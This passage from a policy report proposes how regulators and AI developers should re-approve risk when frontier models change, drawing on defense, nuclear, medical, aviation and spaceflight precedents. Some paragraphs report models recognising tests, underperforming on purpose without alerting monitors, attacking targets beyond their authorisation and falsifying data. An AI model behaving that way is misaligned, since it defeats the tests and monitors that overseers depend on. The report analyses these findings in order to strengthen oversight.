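This method depends on how much detail the plan gives the regulator. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions, which found that they persistently lacked technical details needed to judge a model's reliability and how it changes. The method also depends on the product having a narrow purpose. A maker of warning software can define success with two numbers, but a general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, and meeting a criterion for one is little evidence of how well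 the model performs in the others.

### Modified autonomous weapons

The third method comes from the Defense Department itself. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both approvals again if it "substantially" differs from the original and thereby falls outside what the officials approved. The difference can lie in any of five features:

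- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which it will operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that adversaries are expected to use

The fifth feature is unusual because it concerns what an enemy does to the weapon. If opponents learn to fool its sensors, a version built for use against them may need a new review even if its missions and targets are the same. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a new technique for getting past the safeguards.

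Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff make the decision at each stage, and one of the under secretaries changes between stages. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. The department must still require a documented determination for every exempt system, before development and again before fielding. AI developers could benefit from doing the same, because companies tend to document the changes they review closely, and mistakes are more likely to be among the changes that someone decided not to review.

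The directive also requires the military services and test officials to monitor for changes in design or operating environment that call for more testing. But it sets no threshold for a substantial difference, and there are few precedents. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) observed that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping that waiver, which lets high-level officials skip the review in cases of urgent military need.

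### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing expanded a software function on the 737 MAX after engineers had rated its risk. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended the function to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

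MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. False readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened, found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS and had not consistently updated the hazard and safety assessments. The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that FAA flight-test staff knew of MCAS's greater authority, but that key certification engineers said they did not.

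A rule based on the amount of new code might have missed this change, because much of the added danger came from increasing one number. The nuclear criteria would have worked better, because a false sensor reading was a known kind of malfunction and its consequences at 2.5 degrees were clearly more than minimally worse. The people applying the criteria also have to know about the change. An AI developer could repeat the mistake by letting a coding assistant run commands without asking while its safety staff still rely on a rating from when a person approved each command.

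### Ariane 5

The European launcher Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 but reused its guidance software. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported the causes that July.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the guidance computer shut down. The backup ran identical software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but the developers had kept it running early in the flight to meet an Ariane 4 requirement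 that did not apply to Ariane 5.

Engineers had once considered this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to save computing capacity and partly because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the software's specification.

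A reviewer who compared the old and new software would have found almost no changes. The same is true when a company moves an AI model with unchanged parameters from a customer-service chat into an agent that runs a network. The directive's list of features includes the operating environment, so under that rule someone would at least have had to consider whether the change needed a new acceptance. The rule would still have depended on someone writing down the conditions under which the original margin held.

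### "Substantially modified" in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

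The Act doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. The penalty makes a precise definition enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to write a vague one that is harder to violate.

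Several points remain open:

- The Act regulates models, so it is unclear whether a new scaffold, a connected tool or a higher token limit can amount to a modification.
- It doesn't specify whether a developer should compare a new version with the last one released or with the last one it reported on. A developer that chooses the last release could make a long series of small changes and never publish a new report.
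- Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports but have no duty to publish a framework, so for them there may be no written definition at all.

SB 53 is also a disclosure rule. The developer decides whether a change is substantial, and the public gets the report, but the Act makes no official responsible for accepting the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California has to make early in implementing the law. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks, so a loose reading of "substantial" could spread beyond California.

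### A pre-approved range for an AI model

An AI developer could combine the three methods. It would describe permitted changes in advance, as the FDA's plans do, and keep a written reason for every change it lets through, as nuclear operators do. It would also send certain kinds of change to the authority whatever their measured effect, as the weapons directive comes close to requiring. For the earlier example of a model with a time horizon of 4 hours on hacking tasks and a limit of 8 hours, the range might look like this.

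| Part of the system | The product team may approve | The authority must approve |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Edits to tone, format or product information | Edits that affect what the model refuses or does without asking |
| Parameters | Retraining with a method and a type of data used before | New methods or data, or any training that affects refusals |
| Tools | Tools that only read from listed sources | Tools that send, buy, delete or run something |
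| Token limit | Any limit that the testers have already tried | Any higher limit |
| Safeguards | Stricter filters | Looser filters or less monitoring |
| Users and uses | Nothing | Any new group or use |
| Tests | Extra tasks | Replacing or dropping a test behind the acceptance |

A change in the middle column would also have to pass two tests with pass marks set in advance. The safeguards must work at least as well as before, and the model's time horizon, measured with the best scaffold available, must not exceed 6 hours. The 6-hour cap lets the product team use half the margin and leaves the rest for measurement error and gains by outsiders. If the true horizon is 25% longer than the measured one, a model measured at 6 hours has a true horizon of 7.5 hours, still under the limit.

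### Many small changes

Suppose the product team makes one permitted change a week, and each raises the time horizon by 5%. The horizon passes 8 hours with the fifteenth change, in less than four months.

A team that compared each version only with the previous one would probably miss a gradual increase, because a 5% gain in the time horizon would normally be too small to distinguish from chance variation between test runs. The NRC's guidance allows an operator to disregard an increase that is too small or uncertain to establish. That is reasonable for occasional changes to a reactor, but an AI developer that followed it could record "no increase" fifteen times in a row and end up over the limit.

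The proposed range avoids this because it compares every version with the original acceptance. Small gains add up until they are large enough to measure, and the ninth change, which takes the horizon to 6.2 hours, goes to the authority. Splitting a large change into small ones therefore doesn't avoid review. A fixed starting point also addresses some commenters' concern about the NRC's proposed rule, which was that if one change made a plant safer and a later one undid part of the improvement, the second would need approval even though the plant was still safer than at the start.

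The weak point comes after the authority agrees to go past 6 hours. If it again lets the team use half of what is left, the ceiling rises to 7 hours, then to 7.5, and Wallis's objection still applies. The authority should raise the ceiling only when the developer can show that its measurements have become more accurate or that outsiders have less room to improve on them.

### Changes with effects out of proportion to their size

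Size is a poor way to sort changes to a model, whether a developer measures it in lines of code, training examples or compute. The European Union uses compute, with a one-third threshold. Afdideh and colleagues note that such a threshold may miss techniques that use little compute, such as knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals while it runs. Even an ordinary update can go wrong, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

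The range above doesn't rely on size, so it handles some of these cases. Knowledge editing would go to the authority as a new method, and a prompt edit that unexpectedly made the model better at hacking would fail the 6-hour test. But an update could stay within the range and still increase a danger nobody tests for. For example, retraining the model with a familiar method to make it more helpful in sales calls could also make it much better at persuading people to reveal their passwords. If the tests cover only hacking by computer, the update would pass.

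The nuclear criterion about a different type of accident is meant for such cases, but it depends on engineers who can trace how a new valve affects the rest of the plant. Nobody can yet trace how a set of training examples will affect everything a language model does. The developer has to rely mostly on experience with similar updates, which accumulates slowly. If 40 earlier updates of the same type caused no unpleasant surprises, the true rate of surprises could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a team that retrains every week would have one about every three months. An authority that finds this too frequent should decide on each retrained version itself instead of leaving the decision to the product team.

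## Testing the changed model and rating its risk again

An authority deciding whether to re-accept the risk of a changed model needs to know how much the risk has changed and why. The developer has to test the model again and turn the results into a rating that the authority can compare with the old one. MIL-STD-882 covers the rating in detail but is much less useful for the testing, because an AI model, unlike a brake, may behave differently when it is being watched.

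### Repeating the old test and running a better one

A full retest needs the same two runs as the tests done between assessments. One reuses the recorded tasks, scaffold, token limit and grading, and the other uses the best elicitation methods now available. Testing both the old and the changed model in each set-up gives four success rates, as in this invented example of a model attempting dangerous tasks.

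| | Set-up recorded at acceptance | Best set-up available now |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| Updated model | 12% | 26% |

A developer that used only the recorded set-up would see a rise from 10% to 12% and probably keep the existing acceptance. A developer that tested only the updated model in the best set-up would see 26%, blame the update and perhaps withdraw it, which would leave users with an old model that succeeds 20% of the time. Comparing all four figures shows that most of the rise comes from better elicitation, so the old model also needs a new rating wherever it is still in use. The authority should base its decision on the 26%, which is closest to what people can do with the updated model.

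The two set-ups can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With a similar number of tokens, GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of GPT-6 Astra, succeeded more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol could use many more tokens, and its best result was 30.3%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol.

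Repeating the old conditions exactly includes keeping the wording of the instructions the same. For the same system card, AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises and checked whether it attacked outside targets on the internet. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because a change of wording alone cut the rate thirtyfold, a team that tidied up its instructions between two rounds of testing could easily conclude that the model had become safer when it hadn't.

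Rerunning the old model is also better than looking up its old score. OpenAI has a test in which a model faces a very hard hacking task and can cheat by breaking into a server that is off limits. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. On a slightly updated version of the test later that month, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the break-in 59.6% of the time and succeeded 53.0% of the time. The measures may differ a little, which is another reason not to compare scores across versions. OpenAI also ran the older models on the updated test, so its own comparison is valid. Such reruns are possible only while the old model is still available. For this reason, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, want outside evaluators to keep access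 to superseded models.

The set-up that uses the most compute does not always score highest. Anthropic noted in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at the "high" effort setting rather than the maximum. OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual refusals, which did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting how a virus evolves and slightly worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein. The developer therefore has to try several configurations and report the highest score. Picking the best of several noisy results slightly overstates the capability, but in a risk rating that is safer than understating it.

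### How many runs a comparison needs

Chance alone will make two rounds of testing differ. If a model succeeds at rate *p*₁ before the change and *p*₂ after it, the number of runs needed for each is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, the developer needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or 196 runs for each model. A rise from 10% to 12% requires about 3,800. With 200 runs per cell, the developer in the table above could therefore detect the effect of better elicitation on the old model, but could not tell whether the update had any effect in the old set-up.

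A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real increase will miss one in five, which is too many if the capability is dangerous. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 325 runs instead of 196.

The runs also have to cover enough different tasks. Twenty attempts at each of ten tasks make 200 runs, but they mainly measure how the model does on those ten. On a 60-question test about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2%, just under OpenAI's threshold of 80%. With only 60 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. OpenAI treated the model as above the threshold because of its other results.

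Detecting rare misbehaviour takes far more runs. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce that turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for the older model and 34 times for the newer one. The test was large enough, since detecting a difference of that size takes about 30,000 tasks per model. With 1,000 tasks, OpenAI would have seen about one flag per model.

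Even with a large sample, some of the fall from 73 to 34 may be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor judged the models largely by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning is shorter and less likely to reveal misbehaviour.

If none of *n* runs shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. OpenAI ran 100 trials in which an agent based on Astra received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and no attack succeeded. If each trial counts as one independent run, up to about 3% of such trials could still end in a successful attack.

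### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further improvement. ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, is now saturated. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting tested. Fine-tuning that doubled its skill at such attacks would not change its score. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra has saturated this test and two others, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3.

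Part of Astra's ExploitBench score probably comes from remembering published flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of these, while GPT-6 Sol, which scored 81.7% on the old version, succeeded on 5.5%. GPT-6 Sol's score was about four fifths of Astra's on the old version and about a sixth on the new one. Different scoring may explain some of the wider gap, because the old version gives credit for partial progress.

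A saturated test can still show that a model may have crossed a threshold. Anthropic reports that a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of its threshold for harmful manipulation on a test that appears saturated. Such a result is a reason for caution, but the test can't measure further increases in capability.

When a developer replaces a saturated test, scores on the new test can't be compared with the baseline. The developer can restore the comparison by running the old and changed models on both tests for one round. OpenAI did much of this for biology, where it reported results from two retiring tests a final time and also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new ones. One of the retiring tests also revealed something the model was not supposed to know, that each question had exactly one right answer among five. Some trial versions of the model worked this out from the name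 of a variable in the test software.

### Refusals that hide ability

Astra scored 63.3% on the test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every full or partial refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%.

Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound, since the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. Evaluators handle refusals differently. On a virology test from the non-profit SecureBio, OpenAI reported 55.8% without adjustment and 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio excluded refused questions and got 57.8% with a pre-release version. If a developer switched methods between acceptance and retest, the score could change by several points even if the model's capabilities had not changed.

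If scores are not adjusted for refusals, an update that makes a model refuse more lowers its score even if the model has learned more biology. The developer would then mistake a change in a safeguard for a fall in capability. It is safer to measure capability with a helpful-only version of the model and test the safeguards separately.

Outside evaluators often can't be sure which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt meant for Claude Fable 5, the company's own apps passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. One of these apps noted the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't search the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Customers who used the API got a refusal instead.

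Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who test only the commercial product may mistake its guardrails for the model's limits, and may hit usage limits before they have enough runs for a reliable result. They propose three levels of access. For a minor update, ordinary queries with little background information may be enough. A significant jump in capability calls for some access to the model's internals, and a step change calls for full access, including the ability to fine-tune. The scheme is sensible, but choosing a level requires knowing how much the model's capabilities have changed, which is what the retest is meant to measure. For re-acceptance, it would be safer to start with one level more access than the developer's own estimate suggests.

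### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the findings. At one of the higher effort settings, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing time was so short.

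A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort a comparison between versions. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 6% of the runs they take to be real and in none of those they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 10% of test runs, its measured rate is 5.4%. If the new version recognises half of them, its measured rate is 3%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than 40%, although the new version would behave no better than the old one in real use.

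Developers have known for some time that models can recognise tests. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test is only a partial remedy, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

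Building tests from real work helps more. In OpenAI's simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, Astra remarked on being tested in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original real conversations. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had made such a remark, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the awareness the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement. A judge model comparing simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

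*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critique of OpenAI's report, suggests that some of the better behaviour may be a warning sign. The objection is strong for artificial scenarios like those Apollo used, but weaker for the coding simulation.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the 60 attacks in 499 runs would overstate the danger. But AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits, so a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated offers little protection.

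Capability tests can also be unreliable, because a model may underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it was for earlier models.

### A model moves from advice to action

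The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882 has a separate procedure for software because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine and can't come from historical data. Engineers instead assess how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. The standard defines five categories of software control and combines them with severity to give a criticality index from 1 to 5.

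| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
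| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Categories 2 and 3 also cover some software that only displays information, if people depend on it heavily enough.

For example, a language model might advise staff at a military fuel depot on how to route fuel through the pipes. Staff decide whether to follow the advice, and they set the valves themselves. An automatic cut-off prevents overfilling. A badly set valve could cause a fatal fire, so the severity is Catastrophic. The model belongs in category 4, which gives an index of 3. The depot then adds a scaffold, without changing the model's weights, that lets the model set the valves while staff watch and can stop it. This puts the model in category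 2, and the index becomes 1.

The index determines how much checking the programme must do; it is not a risk rating. At index 3, the programme must analyse the software's requirements and architecture and run in-depth safety tests. At index 1, it must also analyse the detailed design and the code. If it leaves any of this work undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as Medium at index 3 and High at index 1. The programme manager then either funds the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment for risk acceptance. The scaffold therefore raises the default rating from Medium to High.

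The model with its scaffold ends up at index 1 whether the model starts in category 4 or category 3. The starting category is open to dispute because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and the standard reserves that term for mishaps of Marginal or Negligible severity. On a strict reading, advice that could contribute to a fatal fire might belong in category 3, with an index of 2. But the table has an entry for category 4 with Catastrophic severity, which would be pointless on that reading.

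Category 2 also requires enough time to detect a fault and step in. If the model changes valves faster than staff can follow, or runs overnight with nobody on duty, it belongs in category 1. For a Catastrophic mishap the index is 1 in both categories, but for a Critical one it would change from 2 to 1.

Code analysis is the harder problem, because engineers can read the scaffold line by line but can't work out what a model does by reading its billions of parameters in the same way. Taken literally, the rule would leave the checks on every language model at index 1 incomplete and its contribution to risk High. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022), a Navy presentation, sets out fourteen checks for AI across five stages. The standard allows approved alternatives to its tables, so a programme could adopt checks like these. But the accompanying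 guidance calls for any alternative to be at least as rigorous as the original, and it is hard to see how behavioural tests alone could be as rigorous as code analysis.

OpenAI made a comparable change in September 2026, when it put GPT-6 Astra into "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. OpenAI reran many behaviour tests in the new scaffold and added some for long-running work. One new test checked whether an agent kept the permissions for successive jobs separate, which a test of single jobs could not show. A moderate breach occurred in 8.6% of runs with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

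OpenAI relied on its dangerous-capability results for Astra and reported no new tests of dots. This mattered little to the hacking rating, because Astra had already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level. In biology, Astra had reached only High, so a scaffold that made it much more capable could in principle have moved it up a level without OpenAI noticing.

### A fourfold rise and a hundredfold rise

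For the depot as a whole, the programme still needs a risk level. An appendix to MIL-STD-882 gives example probability bands. For a Catastrophic mishap they lead to these levels:

| Probability level | Example band | Risk level if Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.1 or more | High |
| Probable | 0.01 to below 0.1 | High |
| Occasional | 0.001 to below 0.01 | High |
| Remote | 0.000001 to below 0.001 | Serious |
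| Improbable | Below 0.000001 | Medium |

The probability bands are guidance. The mandatory text specifies only that Improbable generally means a probability of less than one in a million, and it requires each programme to document the numbers it uses. In a presentation, the Air Force (2014) allowed its programme offices to add numbers to the probability levels only if the numbers agreed with the standard's verbal definitions.

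Suppose the programme puts the probability of a fatal fire at 0.0005 per depot per year, and a change to the model raises it to 0.002. The probability category goes from Remote to Occasional and the risk level from Serious to High, so the programme needs a new risk acceptance.

Now suppose the probability rises from 0.000002 to 0.0002. That is a hundredfold increase, but both figures are Remote, so the risk level stays Serious. Paragraph 4.3.8 would therefore not require a new acceptance, though the broader paragraph 4.3.7 would.

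The matrix reasonably treats the fourfold rise as more serious, because that rise ends at a probability ten times as high. Across 1,000 depots, the fourfold rise takes fatal fires from one every two years to two a year, while the hundredfold rise takes them from one every 500 years to one every five. But an official who accepted a fire every 500 years would want to know if the estimate rose to one every five. The matrix rating doesn't change because the probability stays within the Remote band, which spans a factor of 1,000, while the Occasional band spans only ten. A developer that writes its own rules could add a trigger for any tenfold rise in the estimated probability, whatever the band.

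The result also depends on the unit of exposure. The appendix permits many units, such as flight hours, miles driven or years of service. If a chat service handles a billion conversations a day and one in ten billion leads to a death, the probability per conversation is far below one in a million. That makes the mishap Improbable and the risk Medium. Measured per year of service, the same rate gives about 36 deaths, which makes the mishap Frequent and the risk High. A developer could lower its rating just by changing the unit, so the baseline should specify the unit. Total deaths can also rise because more people use the service, even if the probability per conversation stays the same.

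### Where the probabilities would come from

The yearly number of disasters from misuse depends on how many people try, how often the model helps them and how often that help turns a failure into a success. A developer can test how often the model helps, but it has little evidence on the other two factors because catastrophic attacks are rare and attackers change their plans when safeguards or models change.

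Testing can't show that a rate falls in the lowest bands either. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that a rate is below 0.001, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. The runs would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model recognises tests.

Misalignment risk is hard to rate because the rate of misbehavior depends so much on the situation. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, reported by OpenAI, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It never did so in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would do. Both figures are fairly precise, but only for that task. Nobody knows how often each kind of situation will come up in use, so there is no sound way to average such rates into a probability of disaster.

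Ratios are easier to estimate than absolute numbers. If a retest shows that a model helps attackers four times as often as before, and nothing else has changed, the number of disasters should also rise about fourfold, even if nobody knows the original number. The ratio is enough to apply paragraph 4.3.7, so that paragraph is more workable for AI models than 4.3.8, even though it is stricter. Paragraph 4.3.8 also requires the original number, because a fourfold rise could leave the risk level unchanged or raise it, depending on the starting point.

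When data is lacking, engineers using MIL-STD-882 can describe likelihood in words, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", instead of numbers. For software defects, another appendix suggests counting the remaining independent barriers that could keep the defect from causing a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with no barriers left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

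While the depot's model only advises, a bad suggestion has to get past both the staff and the automatic cut-off, so the risk is Medium. Once the model sets the valves and the staff stop paying close attention, only the cut-off remains, and the risk is Serious. Counting barriers this way works only if they are independent. If one prompt gets past both a model's refusals and the AI filter that checks its answers, the two count as one barrier.

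AI developers mostly rely on written arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. The advantage of such an argument over a bare number is that critics can test each premise. For instance, if a new scaffold made Opus 5 much more capable than Fable 5, the comparison would fail and Anthropic would know which part of the argument to redo.

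Any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 also carries over into the argument, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous task. "Very low" also has no fixed numerical meaning. Two officials could both accept a very low risk when one means a chance of one in a thousand and the other means one in a million.

A written argument for re-acceptance should therefore include a range of probabilities, even a wide one, with the reasons for both ends. If the experts put the chance of a Catastrophic mishap between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year, the range covers both Serious and High risk. The authority should treat the risk as High until better evidence narrows the range.

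## Who accepts the changed risk

Once a developer has rated the changed model's risk, someone has to accept or refuse it. In US defense programmes, the rating determines who decides. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly leave the decision with the same few people whatever the rating. When a customer or an unrelated third party changes the model, it is often unclear whether anyone has to decide.

### Defense officials for each risk level

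Under the policy Gill described in 2012, the programme manager accepts Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a military service. The department's acquisition instructions, not MIL-STD-882, set who accepts each level of risk, and they can change without an amendment to the standard. A programme should therefore check the instruction now in force.

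When the army truck's brake fires turned out to be more common than engineers had thought, the risk rose from Serious to High. The executive officer who had accepted it did not have the authority to accept a High risk, so the decision passed to the acquisition executive. At the fuel depot, the default rating rose from Medium to High once the model began to set the valves, so the decision would pass from the programme manager to the acquisition executive, skipping the executive officer.

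Moving the decision up to a superior has two advantages. The official who first accepted the risk has a reason to defend that choice and probably wants the programme to stay on schedule, while a superior has less at stake in any one programme. The superior also usually controls more of the money needed for a fix.

The users' representative must concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, and should hold a rank comparable to that of the authority who accepts the risk. Gill describes this concurrence as a recommendation, so the authority may still refuse a risk that the users are willing to take. In a programme shared by several services, each service's users must concur, and the lead service's acquisition executive should decide on High risks.

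The programme manager's own office usually produces the risk rating, which is a weakness in the process. A manager who rates a risk Medium keeps the decision and doesn't need the users' formal concurrence, but if the rating is Serious, a superior decides. This matters more for AI models because the estimates are so uncertain. If the experts' range of probabilities covers both Serious and High risk, choosing a figure within it also determines which official decides, so someone who doesn't answer to the programme manager should choose it.

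### Approval at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, staff experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment or development can go ahead. After approving the report, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

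The board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. This argument deserves the extra scrutiny because a company can nearly always point to a competitor.

However, the rule depends on the type of argument and only indirectly on the level of risk. If a retest showed that the risk from a model had grown tenfold, the chief executive and the officer could still approve it by themselves, provided they concluded that the benefits justified it without relying much on competitors. The policy also makes the officer responsible for judgment calls about its interpretation, so one of the two people who would lose sole authority may decide whether the comparison with competitors played a "major" role.

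This procedure covers only Risk Reports. For a change between reports, the policy relies on the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. Other people have ways to object. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the trust can request an outside review.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Reaching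 a higher threshold changes what the company must do, but the framework does not name a different decision-maker for it.

OpenAI also divides responsibility for compliance by region. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code of Practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. In principle, they could object to a changed model that OpenAI's leadership in the United States had approved.

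| | Who accepts the risk | Does a higher risk change who decides? | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense programme | Programme manager, programme executive officer or component acquisition executive | Yes, at Serious and again at High | Users' representative concurs for Serious and High risks |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not directly; the board and trust must also approve if comparison with competitors plays a major role | Board and trust receive other reports after approval |
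| OpenAI | Company leadership | Not under its framework; a higher level requires stronger safeguards | Safety Advisory Group recommends; a board committee oversees |

AI companies have a practical reason to make the chief executive the first person to accept a risk. A military service runs too many programmes for its acquisition executive to study every minor hazard, whereas an AI company has only a few leading models and its chief executive can consider each of them. But a risk then can't be escalated any further within management. The next step is the board, whose members don't run the product, and after that the government.

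Neither company describes an equivalent of the users' representative. Anthropic's trust comes closest, since its approval is sometimes required. A customer representative would not be enough, because the people most exposed to a biological attack or a hacked hospital may never have used the model.

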